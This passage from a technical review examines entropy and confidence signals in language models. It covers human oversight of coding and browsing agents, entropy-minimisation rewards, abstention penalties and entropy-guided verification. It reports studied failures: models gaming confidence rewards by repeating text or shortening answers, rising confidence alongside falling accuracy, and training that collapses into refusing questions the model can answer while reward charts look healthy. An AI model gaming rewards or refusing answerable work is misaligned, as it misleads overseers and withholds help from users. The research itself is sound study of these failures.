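Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks that participants could run. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers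 57 per cent.

If reviewers caught only 39 per cent of the errors sent to them, the decision in the cost example would change. Reviewing an error would save an average of 28/71 of 20, or about 7.9, so a review costing 2 would be worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeded 25 per cent, instead of 10. At the threshold of 0.3 nats, reviewers would miss about 27 of the 45 errors they received, and the total cost would be about 850 instead of 300.

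People may do better with cases a system has flagged, because participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible check to fail. But the failed check came with a comment identifying the problem, whereas high entropy only indicates that something may be wrong. Any increase in vigilance may also be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

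Presenting an agent's work more clearly can save reviewers time without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, people and agent together got 10 of 12 completed attempts wrong on a task comparing aquarium ticket prices. The researchers later built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

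Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases that plaintiffs can win because the defendant has not responded. When an assistant pointed them to the passages relevant to each legal requirement, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they worked 24 to 34 per cent faster. For some requirements, the sample had too few defective cases to show whether the assistant helped reviewers catch them.

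## What happens when abstention or confidence is rewarded

The systems described so far compute a model's entropy from outside, and software or a person acts on the result. The model receives no reward for a high or low value. But training can reward low entropy itself, or the decision that entropy is used to make, such as whether to abstain. The reward can then increase even if the model's answers become no more accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. Its entropy would fall if it learned to give the right answer every time, but it would also fall if it learned to give the wrong answer every time.

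### Low entropy as the reward

Entropy minimisation drops the checker that RLVR relies on and gives each response y a reward of

r = −(1/|y|) Σ H_t,

which is minus its average token entropy. This is an entropy bonus with the sign reversed and no other reward to balance it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that maximising it is the same as minimising policy entropy. They also study two close relatives. One rewards the average log-probability of the chosen tokens. The other, self-certainty, rewards next-token distributions that are far from an even spread over the vocabulary.

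The covariance rule shows why such rewards reliably lower entropy. If the reward for a token is ln p, its covariance with ln p is the variance of ln p, which cannot be negative. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.49, so the rule predicts that entropy will fall by 0.49η, compared with 0.31η when a checker rewards only the most likely token. A checker can also raise entropy by rewarding a rare token, but a reward of ln p is always higher for a more likely token.

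Early results were surprisingly good. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters this way, and it matched or beat versions trained on 60,000 labelled examples. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families and sizes. The method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, which minimises semantic entropy instead, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7 to 51.6 per cent. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a single unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps produced substantial gains, although so little data is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics.

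### Where the early gains come from

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains the gains as sharpening. Its main case is majority voting, in which a response earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the most common answer among the samples and 0 otherwise. Under the formula for π*, this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The paper proves that repeated updates drive the majority answer's probability to 1, provided that answer stays the same and each update increases its probability.

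Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with two possible answers:

| Leading answer | Questions | Chance of being right, before | Entropy before | Chance of being right, after | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 0.7 | 0.61 nats | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0.4 | 0.67 nats | 0 | 0 |

Average accuracy rises from 61 to 70 per cent, although the model has learned no new facts. Taking a majority vote among many samples from the original model would have given the same 70 per cent. In the original model, entropy was slightly higher on the questions where the wrong answer was more likely than the right one. It is now zero on every question, so it can't separate the 30 errors from the 70 right answers.

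To test whether training works this way, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. Three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The effects on other problems were less predictable. Training on six problems where the most rewarded response was usually wrong still corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set.

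Some of the early gain is only formatting. Zhang and colleagues broke down the responses of Qwen2.5-3B to about 500 problems from MATH-500. Before training, 291 contained the right answer, but 31 of these failed to put it in the required box. After 20 steps, 289 were right and only one had the wrong format, so measured accuracy went up while the number of right answers did not. After 40 steps 261 were right. (The paper gives 235 for this last figure, apparently because it swaps the totals for right and wrong answers.)

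### Accuracy falls while confidence rises

Longer training usually undoes the gains. Zhang and colleagues trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, and accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps before declining. These are the percentages on MATH-500 with self-certainty as the reward:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
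| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

The mathematics model kept improving, perhaps because its leading answers were more often right, while the instruct model got worse from the start. Results also varied by benchmark. With token entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1 to 78.8 per cent on MATH-500 over 80 steps but fell from 50.0 to 30.8 per cent on the harder AIME 2025.

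Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to how much the model rechecks its work. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the right remainder in a polynomial division but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 training steps, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80, it rushed through the algebra and gave a wrong answer. Words such as "wait" and "however", which tend to have high entropy, became rarer over the same period.

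They also argue that a model must start with high entropy to benefit. When they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruct version in different proportions, mixtures that started at 0.49 nats or more improved, and those at 0.44 or less hardly did. But base models also make more formatting mistakes, so their higher entropy may only be correlated with having more mistakes that are easy to fix.

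Later, longer experiments found the same pattern. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with rewards based on either majority voting or true labels. Majority voting kept pace at first, but then accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tuned four training settings for each of five such rewards, and nearly every run eventually degraded. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. Training this way did less damage on small datasets, so they still recommend it for adapting a model to a narrow set of test problems.

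Wrong majority answers seem to be a main cause of collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed when it trained on its own majority answers. Before the collapse, a growing share of those answers was wrong, and each round of training reinforced the wrong ones. Masking the wrong answers stabilised training.

A model can also exploit these rewards in ways unrelated to its beliefs. A response can lower its average token entropy by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict, and He and colleagues saw this with both of their entropy rewards. Responses can also become much shorter. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems using four confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens. He and colleagues had expected such averaging to remove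 the incentive for short answers, but responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. With a reward based on test cases, they stayed at about 5,300. The best of the confidence rewards reached 16.6 per cent accuracy at step 30 and then levelled off or declined. Accuracy with the self-certainty reward was down to 9.3 per cent by step 200.

In these runs, a monitor that treats falling entropy as a sign of growing competence would give its most favourable readings near the end, when the model is at its worst. Entropy might still rank answers within a single checkpoint, since the average doesn't determine the ranking. But the sharpening theorem implies that the differences this ranking depends on shrink towards zero.

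### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Rewarding abstention seems safer because it encourages a model to admit doubt, whereas ordinary grading encourages it to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, et al., 2025) considers a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises its expected score. Of two models with equal knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that abstains when unsure.

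Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Semantic entropy would have flagged such scattered answers, but a model has no incentive to act on its uncertainty when it is trained and selected on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no such credit, and the other gave partial credit.

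"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. It proposes that those benchmarks instead state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is Chow's rule with λ = t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 0.75, for example, an error loses 3 points.

The argument is sound about which response scores best, but it does not establish that a model trained on such scores will learn to give that response.

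### How a penalty can teach total refusal

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that training can go badly wrong with exactly this kind of score. With Chow's scoring and a penalty of λ for an error, an answer with a chance q of being right earns on average

m(q) = q − λ(1 − q).

For λ = 4.5, the threshold is 0.82. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right scores 0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3 = −0.65 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 0.9 chance scores +0.45 on average, so the model should answer.

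Suppose the model answers with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a score that training can adjust, and v₀ is its value before training. The gradient that moves v is

P(1 − P) · [ m(q) − β(v − v₀) ].

The first term in the brackets is the pull of the reward. The second is the pull of the KL penalty back towards the original model. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which goes to zero as the model stops answering. For a question with q = 0.9, a model that originally answered 88 per cent of the time and a β of 0.001, the pulls towards answering are:

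| Probability of answering | P(1 − P) | Pull of the reward | Pull of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.00007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 0.000001 |

Both pulls are still in the right direction, but they are too weak to have much effect when the model refuses almost every prompt. The KL penalty therefore weakens at the point where developers need it.

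Hard questions can move the model into this region because all questions share the same weights. Suppose 80 of 100 questions have a q of 0.25 and 20 have a q of 0.95. Answering everything scores −2.36 per question, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the 20 easy ones scores +0.15. Total refusal therefore achieves 94 per cent of the possible improvement, and the quickest way to reach it is to lower v for every question at once. Che and colleagues prove that the average loss then shrinks roughly like 1/t, where t is training time. The average reward rises steadily towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart.

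### What the proof assumes

The collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse:

- answering every question must lose points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the threshold;
- the choice to answer must depend on a shared score with a limited range, so that the model cannot easily separate easy questions from hard ones;
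- abstaining must be an action that the model samples during training.

If each question had its own adjustable v, training would approach Chow's rule as β became small. The 1/t law also needs technical conditions, which the researchers checked in their runs. Even when these hold, the model can eventually recover from the collapse by learning to favour the easy questions, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how far it has to separate them. The proof for complete written responses assumes that separate parameters produce answers and refusals, which is not true of an ordinary language model.

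The first condition may be common. AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark, scores answers +1, −1 or 0. At its launch, only three of more than 36 models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that most of the others would start to drift towards refusal if developers trained them on that score. Their inference assumes that the models refuse whenever their confidence falls below a sharp threshold.

An entropy bonus does not prevent the collapse, because its push on v, −αvP(1 − P), contains the same vanishing factor. At an answer probability of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.005, the bonus pushes towards answering with a force of about 0.000005, while a question with a q of 0.25 pushes the other way with a force of 0.0003. A KL penalty with its two distributions swapped would work better, because its pull stays near β times the original answer rate, but standard RLHF does not use that version.

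### How group normalisation moves the threshold

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can erase the size of the penalty. Once the model rarely answers, a group of G responses will usually contain at most one answer, with reward r, and G − 1 abstentions with reward 0. The group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

(r − r/G) / ( |r|√(G − 1)/G ) = ±√(G − 1).

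If one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. The average advantage is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), where q is the probability that the answer is right and G is the group size, so it is positive whenever q exceeds 0.5. An answer with a q of 0.7 gets +1.06 on average, so training encourages it even though its average score under the intended rule is −0.65 when the penalty is 4.5.

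This effect occurs only when the model rarely answers. When answers are common, the group's statistics reflect the real penalty, and training discourages these answers again. For questions with a q between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly 1/G, so how often the model answers them depends on the group size G, which developers choose for other reasons. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the intended threshold but does not prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every response is an abstention does not help either, because it concentrates the same total push into fewer, larger steps.

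### Tests on two model sizes

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions, 80 per cent of them hard for the model and 20 per cent easy. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They used a training method without group normalisation to rule that out as a cause.

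The 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering, measured on 500 easy held-out questions, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to respond, the model still answered correctly between 94 and 97 per cent of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty, the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the gradient of the reward in the collapsed model was zero, and the gradient of the KL penalty was nearly zero.

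The only training run of the seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model hardly answered for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, with a median back at 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The smaller model did not recover within 8,000 steps.

These experiments demonstrate the mechanism clearly, but under conditions chosen to produce it. The mix of questions guaranteed that answering everything would lose points, and nobody has tested refusals in free text, where the model can hedge or decline at any point. The result still complicates the use of entropy as a safety signal. At an answer probability of 0.008, the choice between answering and refusing has an entropy of 0.05 nats, so the policy looks nearly certain even though it refuses questions the model can answer. Average reward also hides the problem, so a developer who trains on such a score would need to track how many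 questions the model answers and how often it is right when forced to answer.

### Reporting a confidence instead

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The report earns a Brier score,

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report has the highest expected score. If q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 and reporting 1 earns 0.70. The expected score changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c), which does not contain the probability of answering. The incentive to correct a bad report therefore remains strong until the report is accurate.

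On hard questions, the Brier score alone can reward a model more for giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence than for trying to answer correctly. A model that reports its true chance q of being right receives 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.79 at a q of 0.3 but 1 at a q of 0. The proposal therefore adds a reward α for each right answer, with α greater than 1. At an α of 2, the same model receives 1.39 at a q of 0.3 and 1 at a q of 0, so switching to certainly wrong answers would lower its reward.

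Software applies the threshold only at deployment, showing an answer if c is above 0.82, for example. If errors become more or less harmful, the operator can move the threshold without retraining the model. The threshold has to stay out of training because training that gave no feedback when the reported c was below the threshold did worse in simulation.

In the language-model tests, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent for the smaller model, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The average squared error of the reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22, which is a weak result. If the figures cover the same questions, a model that always reported 69 per cent confidence would have an error of 0.21. The single run with the larger model ended at 94 per cent accuracy and an error of 0.05, again about what a constant report would achieve. The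 tests show that this kind of training avoids the collapse and improves the answers, but they provide little evidence that the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, which is what an operator would use them for. Che and colleagues attribute the smaller model's weak result to the small linear classifier that produced the reports. They did not test confidence stated in words. Kumaran and colleagues, whom they cite, found that such statements track a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is correct.

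### Other results with confidence and abstention rewards

In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward that combines correctness and a Brier score, and proved that the best policy under this reward is both accurate and calibrated. The later analysis adds an explanation of why the alternative can fail and why correctness needs the larger weight.

Rewarding abstention has also worked in practice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for answering correctly or expressing uncertainty and 0 for answering wrongly. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 per cent of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy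 on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. It then got about 27 per cent of all questions wrong, whereas before training it had rarely abstained and got most of them wrong.

On its own, that reward should have made the model refuse every question, since abstaining always earns 1 and answering never earns more. Something else must have kept the model answering, perhaps the KL penalty, other tasks in the training mix or a limited number of steps. Che and colleagues explain more specifically why two other methods, TruthRL and TIAR, succeeded. Both set λ to 1, so the intended threshold is already 0.5 and group normalisation cannot change it. Their training questions may also have been easy enough that answering earned more than abstaining on average. If so, the same reward could fail on harder questions or with a weaker model.

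## Using entropy to decide what to verify

Operators often fix the number of checks in advance, because each one takes a reviewer's time, a test run or a call to a stronger model. Rather than escalate every case above a risk threshold, they then rank the outputs by risk and check the riskiest first until they reach that number. They can use entropy to rank whole outputs or single steps within a chain of reasoning.

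### A budget of 200 checks

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and the operator can afford 200 checks, each of which finds any error present. A random selection would contain about 20 errors. Suppose that 30 per cent of the 200 outputs with the highest entropy are wrong:

| How the operator chooses 200 outputs | Errors found | Errors left among the other 800 | Error rate of the unchecked outputs |
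|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Highest entropy, 30% hit rate | 60 | 40 | 5% |
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The assumed hit rate is realistic. A score that only sorted the outputs into these two groups would have an AUROC of 0.72. The ranking halves the number of errors that get through, but 40 of the 100 still do.

If the budget allows a fixed number of checks, the threshold can be calculated from the scores. In *Retrieval as a Decision*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) collect scores on a set of development questions and set the threshold so that the desired share of scores exceeds it. For 200 checks per 1,000 outputs, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the scores.

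Choosing what to verify by entropy alone means treating all errors as equally harmful. An output with a 10 per cent chance of a $1,000 error has an expected loss of $100, while one with a 40 per cent chance of a $50 error has an expected loss of $20. If both checks cost the same, the first output should be checked before the second, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

### Tokens where the reasoning branches

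A long chain of reasoning has few high-entropy tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve competition problems and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20 per cent were above 0.672 nats. Tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect one part of the argument to the next or introduce an assumption. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

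The researchers call high-entropy tokens forking tokens because the reasoning can go in different directions from them. To test this, they changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it at forking tokens worked much better than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense.

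Forking tokens also matter in training. When RLVR updated only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than with updates on all tokens. Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way. Training on only the other 80 per cent of tokens made performance much worse. RLVR changed the location of the forks only slightly, as about 87 per cent of the high-entropy positions in a 14-billion-parameter model were the same before and after training.

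Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Connecting words such as "because" and "first" had higher average entropy than other tokens. So did sentences in which the model checked its own work, which the researchers identified by words such as "verify". After reinforcement learning, sentences of a kind the base model rarely wrote also had higher entropy, such as those turning a system of logarithmic equations into a linear system.

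### A choice need not be a mistake

A high-entropy token marks a choice, and every option may be sound. A model choosing between factoring a quadratic and using the formula can reach the right answer either way. The token may also begin a self-check, which may reduce the risk of error. Often the choice is only about wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used to plan the solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning.

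Mistakes can also occur where entropy is low. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that numbers in mathematical reasoning tend to have low entropy, partly because the model has only ten digits to choose from. A checker that read only the high-entropy tokens would skip many of the places where a wrong calculation appears. In its main experiment, six models answered from a selection of their own reasoning sentences, and selecting by high or low entropy was no better than selecting at random.

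Entropy peaks may be more error-prone than other positions. Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, examined 50 peaks and found that 39 led to a flawed step. Judging whether peaks are more error-prone, and by how much, also requires the share of flawed steps elsewhere, which can be high in a weak model. According to *FoE* (2026), new errors are most likely where a passage's entropy is both high on average and highly variable.

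### Cutting reasoning into steps

A process reward model is a trained verifier that scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. To train one, developers have to decide where steps begin and end, and many simply use line breaks. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use entropy peaks instead:

1. A language model writes a solution, always taking the most likely token, until the entropy at some position exceeds 1.0.
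2. There the solution splits in two, one branch for each of the two most likely tokens. Brackets and similar symbols don't count.
3. Both branches continue in the same way, which produces a tree of solutions.
4. Each fragment between two splits gets a label based on how many of the solutions that pass through it reach the right answer. If three out of four do, the label is 0.75.
5. The verifier learns to predict these labels.

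Only the final answers need grading. On MATH problems, the 72-billion-parameter verifier judged 88.4 per cent of solutions correctly, against 87.8 per cent for a strong verifier from the Qwen developers. The accuracy gap is too small to matter, so the main result is that the 72-billion-parameter verifier used only 1.5 per cent as much step-level training data. It also did better than two earlier methods that the researchers retrained on the same problems and base models. Entropy only sets the boundaries between steps, and the trained verifier decides whether a step is good.

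*PRPO* (2026) applies the same idea during reinforcement learning. It splits each response at its highest entropy peaks, with a minimum distance between splits, and scores the segments with a process reward model.

### Branching where entropy is high

A system can also use extra computation where the model is uncertain. In ordinary beam search, the system keeps several partial solutions, or beams, and extends each in several ways at every step, and a verifier picks the best. When the model is confident, most of these extensions are nearly identical. Entropy-Gated Branching, the method of Li and colleagues, extends a confident beam only once. If entropy exceeds a threshold at any token in a step, the system returns to the first such token and starts several branches there. With four beams and four branches, a step with one uncertain beam produces 7 candidates instead of 16.

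The researchers tested six Qwen3 and Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on five sets of mathematical and financial problems. Their method was more accurate than beam search in 20 of the 30 combinations, tied in two and less accurate in eight. It was also 31 to 75 per cent faster. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | One response | Majority vote of 16 | Beam search | Entropy-Gated Branching |
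|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.8% | 42.8% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% | 57.8% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 84.2% |

For the Llama models, beam search also achieves most of the improvement over a single response, so that improvement comes from searching with a verifier. Using entropy mainly reduces the computation the search needs.

Similar methods have to filter out entropy peaks that do not matter. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) uses the model's attention to exclude words such as "the" and "it", where the uncertainty is about sentence structure. *TreeAdv* (2026) keeps a list of formatting tokens at which it never branches. For agents, *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) measures entropy after each tool call and is more likely to sample extra branches when entropy has risen.

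### Looking things up

High entropy can also trigger a search for documents. Lin and colleagues explain that retrieval helps when it removes more uncertainty than it adds, since irrelevant or conflicting passages can mislead a model. They describe FLARE, a method that drafts the next sentence and searches if any token's probability is below a threshold. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) supports using uncertainty to decide when to retrieve. On two question sets, answers written without retrieval became less accurate as the model's uncertainty rose.

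The gate that Wang, Wei and Ling propose is simpler. The model drafts 20 tokens without any documents, and the system searches only if their average entropy exceeds a threshold. The researchers compared this with a margin score, which is high when the model's two leading tokens have similar raw scores. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

| Rule | Questions searched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
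| Never search | 0% | 80.8% |
| Always search | 100% | 67.6% |
| Entropy | 52.4% | 74.4% |
| Margin | 0.1% | 83.8% |

Searching lowered accuracy on average, and entropy did not identify the questions where searching would help. Searching on a random 52.4 per cent of the questions would have given about 73.9 per cent accuracy. The margin score's apparent three-point gain is also doubtful. Searching on one question in a thousand can change accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so most of the gain must have another cause.

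The same entropy threshold of 0.80 triggered a search for only 2.8 per cent of these questions with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers attribute Llama's excess searches to its sharper distributions, but sharper distributions have lower entropy and should exceed a fixed threshold less often. Setting a separate threshold for each model to match a search budget would at least have avoided the excess.

To decide when to search during long reasoning, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, combine the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in a step, and agreement among three continuations. They avoid token probabilities because these are not available for some commercial models. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, their system scored 71.2 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer, with 1.8 searches per question, compared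 with 65.4 and 3.4 searches for a method that searched at fixed intervals.

### Scoring the course of entropy

An average discards the order in which entropy rises and falls. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, argue that wrong solutions have unstable entropy, and they count two patterns. A burst is a position from which entropy rises by more than a threshold over the next w tokens. A rebound is a position where entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a threshold. The Entropy Dynamics Instability Score is

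EDIS = ½ (bursts + rebounds) · (1 + variance of the entropy).

Suppose five tokens have entropies of 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, w is 2 and both thresholds are 0.5. This sequence has one burst, from the first token to the third, and two rebounds, at the third and fifth tokens. The variance is 0.11, so EDIS is 1.5 × 1.11, or 1.67. Five tokens at a constant 0.44 have the same average entropy but an EDIS of zero.

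The researchers tested the score on GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, four sets of mathematics problems. Across 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for average entropy. When they used EDIS to weight votes among 16 candidate answers, overall accuracy was 60.6 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent with average entropy and 46.2 per cent for a plain majority vote. On AMC 2023, however, EDIS did slightly worse than the plain vote.

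In another test, they generated 128 responses per problem and kept the eight with the lowest EDIS. The average accuracy of the kept responses can be compared with that of eight unfiltered ones:

| Model | Eight unfiltered responses | Best eight of 128 by EDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 58.8% | 62.2% |

The gain was small for the strongest model. The larger gains may come partly from discarding garbled text, since one of the paper's examples of a failed response contains stray Thai characters.

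EDIS may also depend less on the order of events than its name suggests. About half of all tokens can have almost no entropy, so the lowest earlier entropy soon approaches zero, and from then on the rebound count is the number of tokens above the threshold. Neither count is divided by the length of the response, so long responses tend to score higher. Length alone can be a strong signal in mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length on MATH-500 across eight model settings. *EDIS* does not include length in its comparison of voting methods, so it is unclear how much the pattern of entropy adds beyond length.

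Another group's results suggest that changes in uncertainty during reasoning can help predict whether an answer is right, but not on every task. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, simple classifiers based on features of these changes had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.79 for five models on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, with two models near chance. Zhu and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they note that their thresholds need adjusting for each model.

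### Length, agreement and trained verifiers

Before relying on entropy, an operator should compare it with other signals at the same total cost. Althoubi's experiments allow part of this comparison. They cover five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with eight responses per problem:

| Signal | Extra responses needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer tokens | None | 0.389 to 0.803 |
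| Length, open-ended mathematics | None | 0.757 to 0.965 |
| Length, multiple choice | None | 0.521 to 0.798 |
| Entropy over eight sampled answers | Seven | 0.828 to 0.879 |

Length takes no extra computation to measure and worked well in mathematics, but its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other benchmarks. In *U-Space* (2026), length was a useful signal in aggregate, but right and wrong answers overlapped too much in length for it to be reliable on single answers. Other signals can also partly reflect length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model on MATH-500, but only 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

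Agreement among samples was the most consistent of these signals, but whether it is worth paying for depends on the cost of a check. In the example with 1,000 outputs, sampling seven more responses for each means generating 7,000 responses. If a response costs 1 cent and a human check costs $2, the sampling costs $70, as much as 35 checks. To beat token entropy, the remaining 165 checks would have to find more than 60 errors, a hit rate above 36 per cent. If the check is an automatic test that costs no more than a response, testing all 1,000 outputs is cheaper than sampling.

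A trained verifier can choose among answers better than a majority vote can. Cao and colleagues had verifiers pick the best of 128 solutions, and their 72-billion-parameter model consistently beat a majority vote. Li, Callanan and colleagues also report higher accuracy for verifier-guided search than for voting when both use the same number of candidate solutions. But this comparison leaves out the verifier's computation. Their verifier has seven billion parameters and their smallest generator only one billion, so the advantage would be smaller if total computation were equal. A verifier also needs suitable training data, which is easier to obtain in mathematics than in most other fields.

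A better AUROC does not always improve decisions. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time. For verification, signals should therefore be compared by how many errors each one helps find within the budget.

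### Random checks on low-entropy outputs

An operator who checks only the highest-ranked outputs doesn't learn how many errors the rest contain. In the example, the operator finds 60 errors in 200 checks but has no evidence about the 40 in the remaining 800. The operator would greatly overestimate the total by applying the 30 per cent error rate to all outputs, and would underestimate it by assuming that the unchecked outputs are right.

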